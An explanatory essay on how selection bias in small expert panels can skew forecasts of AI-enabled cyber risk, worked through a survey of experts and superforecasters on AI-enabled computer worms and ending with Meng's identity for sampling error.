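# Selection bias in expert panels that forecast AI and cybersecurity risk

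## Why forecasts of AI cyber risk depend on small groups of experts

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the answers of a sample and those of the larger group it represents, caused by who ends up in the sample. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the risk of cyberattacks are vulnerable to it because many come from a few dozen people or fewer, whom the organisers found through their own contacts. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to be invited to such a panel and to accept. The panel's dates and probabilities could then differ from those that cybersecurity experts as a whole would give.

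Regulators have begun to ask for estimates of AI risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on companies to estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that there is no agreement on what those methods are. For now, experts do much of the estimating.

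### What tests and past attacks leave open

The most direct evidence about AI and hacking comes from capability tests, in which researchers give a model a practice target and record whether it gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on its hardest test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favored the model because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

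Suppose a bank wants to know what this result means for next year's losses. It would need to know how many criminal groups will use such a model, how often, against whom, and what each break-in will cost. The test supplies none of these figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as a product of three terms, which for cyberattacks come to roughly this:

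expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If 1,000 attacks are attempted each year and 2% succeed at a cost of $500,000 each (invented figures), the expected annual loss is $10 million. A new AI model that doubles the success rate raises the loss to $20 million. If the model also leads to ten times as many attempts, the loss is $200 million. A capability test can help estimate the success rate only for targets that resemble the practice network, and it doesn't measure how many people will attempt attacks.

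Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, is the standard example of a capability that advanced faster than its effects, probably because writing the email was never the hard part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a jump in phishing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. An industry group's count of attacks rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a programme that had given away free domain names.

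That example is old, and events in 2026 have been less reassuring. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks by then. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026), a phrase that does not give the size of the increase. Even someone who had read the spring's test results correctly would not have known in which month attacks would increase, or by how much.

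Some data on past attacks exist, but damage estimates vary widely between sources, and the common vulnerability databases typically do not record whether an attacker used AI, as participants in a workshop of 22 experts told Jackson and colleagues. The data also come from a time when AI was weaker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws on historical attack rates for its estimates, and its baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. That was a fair description as recently as May 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark.

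In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The NCSC now considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

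Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people who know the subject. Nuclear engineers have long used it for accidents that are too rare to estimate from past counts. Jackson and colleagues argue that in AI risk it partly makes up for tests that do not measure what a risk model needs, but they warn that relying on it heavily moves the uncertainty into the experts' judgment without reducing it. Experts also struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to calibrate on. The procedure is slow and expensive and usually requires an experienced facilitator, which is one reason panels stay small.

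### Three kinds of forecast

Organisers of AI panels ask experts three kinds of question, and the answers are not interchangeable. They ask when something will happen, how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do, and how likely the harm is under a given condition. For example, a family living by a river might ask when the town will finish its new flood wall, how likely the river is to flood their house this winter and what the repairs would cost, or how likely a flood is if the wall is still unfinished in November.

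A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a stated capability. A panel might estimate the year in which a model will be able to break into a well-defended hospital network unaided. Officials sometimes forecast the date of attacks instead. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), for example, reports its chief's warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack requires somebody to use the capability once it exists, so the two dates can be years apart.

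Questions about the probability or cost of harm need an event, a threshold and a deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Researchers can check forecasts sooner when the deadlines are shorter. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters had until 1 July 2026 to say whether such an attack would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country by that date.

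A conditional forecast is an estimate of what would happen if a stated event occurred, such as the arrival of a new AI capability. In a large biosecurity study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had passed certain tests. The difference between two such estimates measures uplift, which is how much AI increases attackers' abilities or the resulting harm. If a respondent puts the chance of an attack at 1% without a capability and 3% with it, the uplift is two percentage points, or a tripling.

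Respondents can answer a conditional question without believing that the condition will be met. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it in 2040 may even give the same answer. But nobody can score their answers if the condition is never met.

Some organisers ask for all three in one questionnaire, as Halstead and Righetti did for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026).

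### How organisers put a panel together

Between a profession and a table of results lie several stages, and each one can change who gets heard:

1. The organisers settle on a target population, the whole group whose views they want to describe. "Cybersecurity experts" is the usual choice, though it needs a country, a level of seniority and a definition of the work before anyone can apply it.
2. They find or build a sampling frame, the list from which they will draw the people to invite. It could be a membership roll, a conference programme or an address book.
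3. They invite people from the list: all of them, a random draw, or the ones they think will reply.
4. Some of those people accept.
5. Some of those who accept finish. In a survey with several rounds, others drop out between rounds.

Losses at the last two stages, when invited people don't take part or don't finish, are called non-response. Non-response does little harm if the people who drop out would have answered much like those who stay. It produces selection bias when people's reasons for staying are related to their answers, for instance if people who find AI alarming are more willing to spend an afternoon on a questionnaire about it. Choosing whom to invite at random guards against bias only at the invitation stage, and doesn't correct for people who are missing from the list or don't reply.

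Cybersecurity workers are harder to list than doctors, who need a licence and whose names are kept by a licensing body. No fixed set of credentials, job titles or licences defines the cybersecurity field, according to the *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). NCSES published a range for the American workforce of 164,000 to 3,492,000 people. The low figure covers a single occupation, while the high one covers nine occupations in which security may be a main or secondary duty. Differences between data sources widen the range further. NCSES also examined 12 data sources from outside the federal government and found none that met federal standards of integrity and objectivity.

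The best-known estimate of the worldwide cybersecurity workforce, 5.5 million people in 2024, comes from the professional association ISC2, as ITPro's *Cyber workforce growth slows as budget constraints hit hiring targets* reports. ISC2 (2024) builds this estimate from surveys and business statistics, starting with the United States. The method estimates how many people work in the field but does not produce a register of who they are.

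Cybersecurity experts do different jobs. Incident responders clean up after break-ins and know what attackers did last month. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software, often with AI tools, and may be the first to notice when a model gets better at their own work. Security managers deal with budgets, staff and uninstalled patches. Intelligence analysts follow particular criminal groups or states and have views on what they want, while academics may know one technique very well but have never handled a live attack. A vulnerability researcher is well placed to judge when AI will be able to write a certain kind of attack code, but less clearly qualified to judge how many gangs would use it. A panel of ten with seven vulnerability researchers therefore draws on different knowledge from one with seven hospital security managers, although a report could describe both as "ten cybersecurity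 experts".

Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that useful forecasts about AI need people who know both the domain and AI development, and that such people are even rarer than experts in the domain alone. No list of them exists, so organisers tend to write to people they know. This produces a convenience sample, in which respondents are chosen because the organisers can reach them rather than drawn at random from a defined population. If those respondents then suggest or invite others, the method is called snowball sampling. Both methods are cheap and quick, and they may be the only practical options for a pilot study. However, both recruit through friendships, employers and shared interests, so a panel can grow without becoming much more varied.

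There are established ways to improve an expert panel's answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Murray and colleagues use a modified version called the IDEA protocol. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also recommends training experts to calibrate their probabilities and choosing diverse panels, so that individual biases average out. Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares, and further rounds of discussion do not add people who were missing from the panel at the start.

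Many organisers add superforecasters to their panels. These are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Organisers choose them for their scores, and they do not represent the cybersecurity profession. It is not yet known whether their skill carries over to technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of an attack.

### Representing a profession and predicting events

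If every cybersecurity expert in a country estimated the probability that criminals using AI will shut down a national payment system next year, the median answer might be 5%. A panel of fifteen, recruited through friends of the organisers, might give a median of 20%. The panel would then misstate the profession's view by 15 percentage points, whether or not the attack happened. Its 20% could still be a better prediction than 5%, or a worse one. A single year would hardly settle which, since an attack and a quiet year are both possible under either estimate. Comparing their accuracy would take a record of many such questions.

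Conversely, a large random sample in which nearly everyone replied might reproduce the profession's 5% estimate almost exactly and still be far off, if the profession itself is badly mistaken.

A panel that doesn't represent its profession and a forecast that turns out wrong are separate problems. Halstead and Righetti, for example, list the unrepresentativeness of their experts and the doubtful accuracy of the forecasts as separate limitations. A minister who tells parliament what "experts believe" needs the panel to represent the profession, but an insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs an accurate forecast and has no particular reason to care whether most security managers would agree with it.

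Testing whether a panel is representative also takes different evidence from testing whether it is accurate. Organisers can test how well a panel represents the profession now, by putting the same questions to people recruited in another way. To test accuracy, they have to wait for events. If a question concerns 2050, or a condition that never comes about, they may still be waiting after every decision the forecast was supposed to inform has been made.

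## A worked case: the survey on AI-enabled computer worms

The worm survey by Halstead and Righetti is a useful case because they describe how they recruited their panel and list many of its weaknesses. They ran the survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, in partnership with the Forecasting Research Institute. Twenty-one people answered the first wave of this pilot in July and August 2025, and 17 answered the second in December 2025 and January 2026.

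A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. The survey covered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked that April. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak and NotPetya in late June.

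These are the only major worms since 2009 in Halstead and Righetti's data, which run to 2023. They conclude that major worms are rare because they depend on scarce "elite exploits", their term for attack code that gives remote control of very widely used software without the victim doing anything. If AI made such code easy to produce, many more people could launch a damaging worm. Halstead and Righetti wanted to know how much more damage to expect in that case.

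### Who took part

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people by email and paid participants about $700 each on average. Some were superforecasters from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The others had expertise in cybersecurity and in AI's effects on it. Thirteen superforecasters answered in each wave. Eight experts answered in the first wave, two of them using a shortened version of the survey, and four answered in the second.

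The experts were a convenience sample. Halstead and Righetti say the sample "may be biased in some respects" and that nobody should take it as representative of cybersecurity experts. They add that some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts of the report, which could be a further source of bias.

The paper reports no question about how worried respondents were about AI before the survey, and it doesn't discuss which way the bias might run. It also omits the experts' jobs, employers, countries and years of experience, and how many of the 33 invitations went to experts. Since 13 superforecasters replied, at most 20 invitations can have gone to experts, so between 40% and 100% of the invited experts took part in the first wave. Non-response would have played no part in that wave if the rate was 100%, but it could have mattered a great deal if the rate was 40%.

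The experts may have been more concerned than their colleagues, for two reasons. People who think AI will make little difference to cybersecurity are less likely to become experts on its effects there. GovAI also concentrates on the security implications of the most advanced AI, and the people it can reach easily probably share that interest. However, the $700 payment gave experts a reason to take part whether or not they were worried. Without a measure of their concern, nobody can tell the net effect of these influences.

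Half the experts who answered the first wave did not answer the second, which raises the same problem. Halstead and Righetti held the second wave partly to improve the questions and partly to let respondents consider a new report by the AI company Anthropic on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. Comparing the first-wave answers of those who stayed and those who left would have shown whether the two groups held different views, but Halstead and Righetti do not report such a comparison.

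Panels of this size are not unusual. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters in a pilot about AI speeding up its own development (METR, 2025). The institute's biosecurity study was larger, with 46 experts.

### Two scenarios and two ways to estimate the risk

Respondents first estimated the risk in a baseline scenario, in which AI improves no further. They then estimated it again, assuming that a study at the end of 2025 had found that access to the leading AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to build elite exploits in three months of full-time effort. Halstead and Righetti call this "Elite Exploit Uplift". They define a moderately skilled hacker as a professional who can spend up to $10,000 on an operation. Respondents thought there were between 10,000 and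 100,000 such people, so the scenario would give 2,500 to 25,000 of them an ability that hardly any have now.

The scenario is also severe because it assumes that anyone can download the models and that no safeguards limit their use. The headline results apply only under these assumptions. Halstead and Righetti also asked about two more cautious policies. Under one, companies keep control of their models and train them to refuse dangerous requests. Under the other, vetted defenders get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in both groups expected either policy to reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much.

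Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways. One was a risk model that divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, respondents estimated capability, which is the probability that a member could launch such a worm within a given period, and willingness, which is the probability that at least one member would do so if able. The probability of an attack from that class is the product:

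p = capability × willingness

The probability of at least one attack from any class is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the probability that one class does not attack. If there were only two classes, with attack probabilities of 10% and 20%, P would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the two probabilities would give 30%, because that double-counts the years in which both classes attack. Multiplying P by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, since that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

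Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage from an attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion, instead of asking respondents, because they considered it a matter of economics more than of cybersecurity. The dollar results for all groups therefore contain the same assumption, which makes them look more alike than the respondents' own judgments were.

The other way was to ask respondents directly for the probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and for the total damage they expected from all such worms that year. Respondents who thought the risk model left out something important could account for it in these answers.

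### What each group forecast

The direct estimates and the forecast dates all come from the first wave. These are the medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from worms in 2026, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
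| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |
| Year in which AI will provide this uplift | 2031 | 2029 |

Halstead and Righetti give the first row only indirectly, by reporting that the probability rose 3.5-fold for the experts and threefold for the superforecasters. Expected damage rose about 4.5-fold for the experts and 3.3-fold for the superforecasters. In the risk model, which counts only the first attack, the new capability added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year.

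The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, which had a much larger group than the panel of eight, also found a large relative increase. Its median expert put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, with a fivefold rise to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities.

The absolute damage forecasts are less trustworthy. Two worms caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, which implies a 13% chance of such a worm per year and an average loss on the order of $1 billion a year. Both groups expected about ten times that loss even without further AI progress. Halstead and Righetti call these baseline forecasts implausible and give more weight to their other methods.

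The question's format may explain part of the excess. Respondents spread their probabilities over ranges of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in its range and summed the results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total, even though the whole range is above Halstead and Righetti's own rough upper limit of $150 billion for a worm today. Respondents could correct the total if it didn't match their beliefs, but people have little intuition for the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in ten thousand. The median expert gave almost the same answer, 0.095%, so the way the experts were recruited doesn't explain this particular excess well.

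### Where the groups disagreed

The table shows the disagreements in the second wave in more detail. It gives median answers for the baseline scenario, with Halstead and Righetti's own estimates in the columns headed "authors". "Willing" is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able. "Able" is the chance that an attacker in the class could build an elite exploit with a year's effort.

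| Attacker | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: super-forecasters | Able: authors | Able: experts | Able: super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Team of 10, such as a criminal group | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% | 27% | 70% |
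| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Everyone agreed that some hobbyist would release a worm if they could, that no hobbyist can build the exploit, and that the strongest states can. But the superforecasters were far more worried than the experts about criminal groups, and the experts were far more worried about the strongest states. Halstead and Righetti thought all three of the more capable classes were very unlikely to attack, because few of their members had done so before and most have strong reasons not to.

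These differences greatly affect the estimated risk. Putting the medians into the formula above, along with each group's estimate of whether the attackers could do the rest of the work of building a worm, gives a rough yearly chance of at least one attack. Without further AI progress, that chance is about 38% for the experts, 26% for the superforecasters and 4% for Halstead and Righetti. Most of the experts' figure comes from the strongest states, while most of the superforecasters' comes from criminal groups and the smaller state teams. The published results come from simulations that use ranges of values instead of medians, so these percentages show only roughly how far apart the groups were.

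Halstead and Righetti nevertheless find broad agreement on the order of magnitude of the risk. The final dollar figures do broadly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all the groups use the same damage estimate. Halstead and Righetti had also moved their own estimates roughly into line with the respondents' answers where the evidence on capability was ambiguous, so their agreement on those points is not independent confirmation of the panel's view.

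A median can also hide a split within a group. Some experts gave the state teams of 100 a 1% to 5% chance of being able to build an elite exploit, and several others gave them more than 50%. Only four experts answered in that wave, and their median of 27% probably falls midway between a low estimate and a high one, at a figure none of them believed.

In a forum discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts have so far been "relatively aligned" on AI risks in biology and cybersecurity. That is only loosely true of the worm survey, since an insurer would set quite different premiums at 41% and 15%. Even closer agreement would not show that the experts represent their profession, because both groups could still differ from the thousands of people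 nobody asked.

### Why the experts' later date is hard to interpret

On a simple account of concern-driven bias, a panel of worried people should give dates that are too early. In this survey, however, the experts gave the later date. Halstead and Righetti's executive summary has 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, while the body of the report has 2032 and 2030. The gap is two years in both places. (Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative, given how much models have improved since.)

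The experts' higher probability of a $10 billion attack seems to fit the simple account better, but pessimism about cyberattacks in general would explain it at least as well. Such pessimism might be common among people who deal with attacks for a living. The experts' estimate was already more than twice the superforecasters' in the baseline scenario, where AI makes no further progress. The new capability then multiplied the estimated risk by similar amounts, 3.5 for one group and 3 for the other. The experts' increase was much larger in percentage points, 29 against 10, mainly because they started from a higher figure. If they had been unusually worried about AI in particular, one would expect a larger difference in the multipliers.

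The later date may also reflect the experts' knowledge of the work. They rated the ability of criminal groups and the smaller state teams to build elite exploits much lower than the superforecasters did. People who think a task is very hard for skilled humans may expect AI to need longer to master it, so an expert could be quite alarmed about AI and still give a late date.

Even so, the comparison can't settle whether the panel was biased, because superforecasters are not a sample of cybersecurity experts. To use invented figures, if the median for the whole profession were 2036, the panel's 2031 would be five years too early, despite being later than the superforecasters' date. If the profession's median were 2028, the panel would be three years too late. Nothing in the survey helps distinguish between these cases.

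Superforecasters are also a selected group, and those who agree to a long survey about AI may follow AI more closely than the rest. If they also expect faster progress, their forecast of 2029 is earlier than the one other superforecasters would have given. Halstead and Righetti write that the recruitment problems they list for experts "are not a concern" for superforecasters. That is reasonable to the extent that nobody presents superforecasters as representing the cybersecurity field, but it doesn't make them a neutral standard for measuring the experts' bias.

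### How much six or eight people can tell

With groups this small, one person can change the result. Suppose six experts had answered 5%, 10%, 35%, 47%, 60% and 80%, which gives a median of 41%. These answers are invented, but the median matches the published one. If a colleague who thought 8% had replied instead of the person who said 60%, the median would have been 22.5%, even though neither the risk nor the profession's opinion of it had changed.

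Even with random recruitment, panels this small would give imprecise estimates of the profession's median. A randomly chosen expert is equally likely to be above or below that median, so the chance that six experts all fall on the same side is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. To be 97% sure of including the median, we would therefore need the full range from the lowest of the six answers to the highest. With four experts, the full range would miss the median one time in eight. On the willingness questions, answers in both groups ran from close to 0% to more than 60%. Halstead and Righetti call their own aggregate statistics fragile.

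These calculations account only for chance. A larger panel recruited in the same way would have a steadier median but could have the same selection bias. Halstead and Righetti justify pooling the answers by citing studies in which a group's median beats individual forecasters, and they write that systematic as well as random errors tend to cancel out. But a worry or blind spot that most of the experts shared would not cancel out.

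### What the shared briefing may have done

Before answering, respondents received a 16-page briefing abridged from an early draft of the report. Halstead and Righetti removed their own probability estimates and the reasons for them to avoid anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. This was sensible, but a text without numbers can still influence a forecast through its examples and the causes it emphasises. Someone who has just read about WannaCry and NotPetya, for example, will find a third such attack easier to imagine.

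The briefing matters most for one of the main findings, that respondents see elite exploits as the main obstacle to damaging worms. Halstead and Righetti hold this view themselves, and they infer from the sharp rise in the risk estimates that respondents share it. If the briefing argued for this view, as the finished report does, some of the agreement may come from what respondents had read. The appendices include the descriptions of release policies shown to respondents but not the briefing, so outsiders cannot judge how strongly it made the case. The experts who had commented on drafts may have seen even more of the authors' reasoning.

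Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, suggests that shared information can bring forecasts closer together. Respondents forecast biological risks, then saw one another's forecasts and the results of a trial that had tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Their risk estimates then fell within a notably narrower range. Because respondents received both kinds of information, the study doesn't show how much the trial results alone would have narrowed the range. Even so, a narrow range of answers may come from shared information rather than from respondents reaching similar answers independently.

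Experts and superforecasters in the worm survey read the same briefing and did not discuss their answers with one another or with the authors. Respondents disagreed widely about which attackers would be willing to act, so the briefing did not produce uniform opinions. It may still have moved everyone's estimates up or down together, and comparing the two groups can't detect that because both read it. This effect is separate from selection bias, since even a perfectly representative panel would be exposed to it.

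Without a briefing, respondents would interpret an unfamiliar scenario in different ways, and some of the variation in their answers would reflect confusion about the question. Next time, Halstead and Righetti would share the full report, including their own estimates. This would give respondents more information and make the reasons for any disagreement easier to see, but it would also bring back the risk of anchoring.

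An organiser can get much of the benefit of both approaches by asking for a few estimates before handing out the briefing and repeating the questions afterwards. The first answers show what the experts believed when they arrived, so selection bias would appear there. Any change in the second answers shows the effect of the briefing, although some people will revise simply because they have had more time to think. Giving randomly chosen halves of the panel different briefings would separate those two effects, but with eight experts, each half would have only four people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

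## How recruiting concerned experts changes dates and risk estimates

A panel's views before any briefing depend on who is recruited, and organisers can fill it with worried experts without meaning to. Suppose experts who are concerned about AI are twice as likely as their colleagues to be in the organisers' address book, twice as likely to accept an invitation and twice as likely to finish the questionnaire. These modest differences multiply, making a concerned expert eight times as likely to appear in the results.

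### How concern affects who takes part

Organisers usually start with people they know. Someone who runs AI risk surveys meets security experts at workshops on the subject, but a hospital security manager who thinks AI risk is mostly sales talk doesn't go to those workshops. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. They are sensible people to ask about AI policy, and engagement isn't the same as worry. Still, a list of people who work on AI risk probably has a smaller share of unworried experts than the profession does.

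Survey researchers often use leverage-salience theory to explain why people accept or decline an invitation. Each feature of a request, such as its topic, length, sponsor or payment, can make a person more or less likely to take part. The size of the effect depends on how much the person cares about the feature and how prominent it is in the request. An invitation headed "Catastrophic cyber risk from AI" makes the topic prominent, so it should appeal most to people who already think the topic is important.

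Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, tested the theory with an experiment that used five survey topics, samples from five populations with known links to those topics, and two levels of incentive. This let them compare how readily people agreed to a survey on a topic close to their own lives with how readily they agreed to one on another topic. People were more likely to take part if the topic interested them, as Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026) note in *Respondents’ Preferred Survey Topics*. Groves and colleagues varied the incentive because they expected payment to narrow this difference, as it may have done in the worm survey.

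The experiment had to infer people's interest from the population they belonged to, much as one might assume that teachers care about schools. Boyle, Berman and colleagues (2019), in *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys*, instead asked nearly 2,000 American adults how important it would be to take part in government surveys on seven topics. Each person then said how likely they would be to answer a survey on a topic they had rated important and, if there was one, on a topic they had rated unimportant. To estimate response rates, the researchers assumed that 90% of those who "definitely would" answer and 45% of those who "probably would" actually do so, and that nobody else does.

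| Importance of the topic to the person | Estimated response rate |
|---|---|
| Very important | 58.4% |
| Somewhat important | 24.8% |
| Not too important | 13.1% |
| Not at all important | 10.4% |

These rates are based on what people said they would do, and everyone in the study already belonged to a survey panel. The bottom row is based on only 102 people. The ratio between the top and bottom rows is 5.6, but few cybersecurity experts are likely to consider AI wholly unimportant to their work, so the ratio between the top two rows, about 2.4, is probably a better guide to how much a panel's topic could affect acceptance.

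Both studies are about interest, however, and an expert can be very interested in AI hacking while thinking that the danger is exaggerated. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a closer parallel to concern in surveys of voluntary work. People who volunteer also answer surveys at higher rates, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate how many people volunteer. Volunteers respond more even within demographic groups, so getting the mix of ages and sexes right doesn't remove the bias. In the same way, if worried incident responders reply more often than unworried ones, a panel with the right number of incident responders will still be too worried.

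Interest can matter again once people have started. *Dropouts on the Web* treats each moment of an online questionnaire as a choice between continuing and stopping. Early on, *Dropouts on the Web* explains, the reasons for accepting still dominate, including interest in the topic, but fatigue and boredom gain strength as the questions go on. A forecasting questionnaire that asks for dozens of probabilities gives them plenty of time to do so. Between the waves of political surveys, too, people with little interest in politics are more likely to drop out, according to research by Frankel and Hillygus that Gummer and colleagues cite. A Delphi study with several rounds is exposed to the same problem. If 90% of concerned experts and 75% of the others stay at each of three stages, 73% of the concerned will finish and 42% of the others, a ratio of 1.7 from drop-out alone. (These retention rates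 are invented.)

In snowball sampling, the panel's makeup also depends on whom respondents recommend. Suppose a fifth of the profession is concerned, and concerned experts name a concerned colleague 60% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. If the organisers start with only concerned people and everyone named takes part, 60% of the first wave of recruits will be concerned. The share falls to 40% in the second wave, 30% in the third and 25% in the fourth, and keeps approaching the profession's 20%. A long chain of recommendations can therefore reduce the organisers' bias, but a panel of 20 is usually full after a wave or two, when it still closely resembles the organisers' circle. If concerned people also accept more readily, the share will stay above 20% even in a long chain.

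A low response rate does not necessarily mean a large bias. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the rate of non-response and the size of the bias. It also describes two Pew Research Center surveys, one with a 25% response rate and the other with 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

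Nearly every question on an AI risk panel is about the topic that attracted people to join, while most subjects in a general opinion survey have little to do with why people agreed to answer.

### Why concern goes with earlier dates and higher risks

Uneven participation shifts a forecast only if concerned experts answer differently from the rest. They probably do, largely because their concern comes partly from their own forecasts. An expert who thinks that AI will soon write working attack code, and that criminals will use it, has more reason to worry than one who thinks this is twenty years off. Recruiting concerned experts is therefore close to recruiting people by the answers they will give.

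An expert's worry and forecast can both come from the same experience. For example, vulnerability researchers who watch a model find in an hour a flaw that would have taken them a week may become more worried and forecast earlier dates. Worry can also affect judgement directly, since worried people may pay more attention to alarming incidents and find it easier to imagine another. Concerned experts also often know one another and read the same material, so if a popular argument is wrong, many of them will make the same mistake.

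Experts' concern should be less closely linked to the dates they forecast than to their risk estimates. Someone may expect AI to master a task late and still be alarmed, because hospitals take decades to replace old equipment or because even a small chance of an enormous loss frightens them. General worry about cyberattacks raises a person's risk estimate but gives them no reason to expect faster progress in AI. In the worm survey, for example, the experts gave higher risk estimates than the superforecasters but a later date.

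### The effect on a probability

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Take a profession of 100,000 cybersecurity experts and ask for the chance of a major AI-enabled attack within five years. A fifth of them are concerned about AI and answer 30%. The rest answer 10%. The mean for the profession is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

Now let the concerned be eight times as likely to take part. For every 100 experts there are 20 concerned people, who count eight times, and 80 others, who count once. That makes 160 to 80, so two-thirds of the panel will be concerned on average. The panel's expected mean is

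⅔ × 30% + ⅓ × 10% = 23.3%

The gap is 9.3 percentage points, even though everyone answered honestly and nobody changed an answer. Reporting the median instead would widen the gap to 20 points, because the profession's median is 10% and the median of a panel with a concerned majority is 30%.

Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way does not reduce the gap between the panel and the profession, because two-thirds of the larger panel will also be concerned. It only reduces the variation due to chance. With 20 respondents, the panel's mean would fall between about 19% and 27% in 95 of 100 repetitions. With 200, it would fall between 22% and 25%. The narrower range makes the larger panel look more trustworthy, but both ranges are entirely above the profession's 14%.

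### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives a formula for this kind of error. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the gap between a sample's mean and the population's is always the product of three terms:

bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population, which measures how much people disagree. The correlation ρ, also taken across the whole population, is between taking part (1 if a person does, 0 if not) and the answer that person gave or would have given.

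The formula follows from the definition of a mean. The gap equals the covariance of the answers with the ones and zeros, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f) / f). The derivation doesn't depend on how the organisers recruited people, so the formula is true of any sample, including random ones, in which ρ averages zero.

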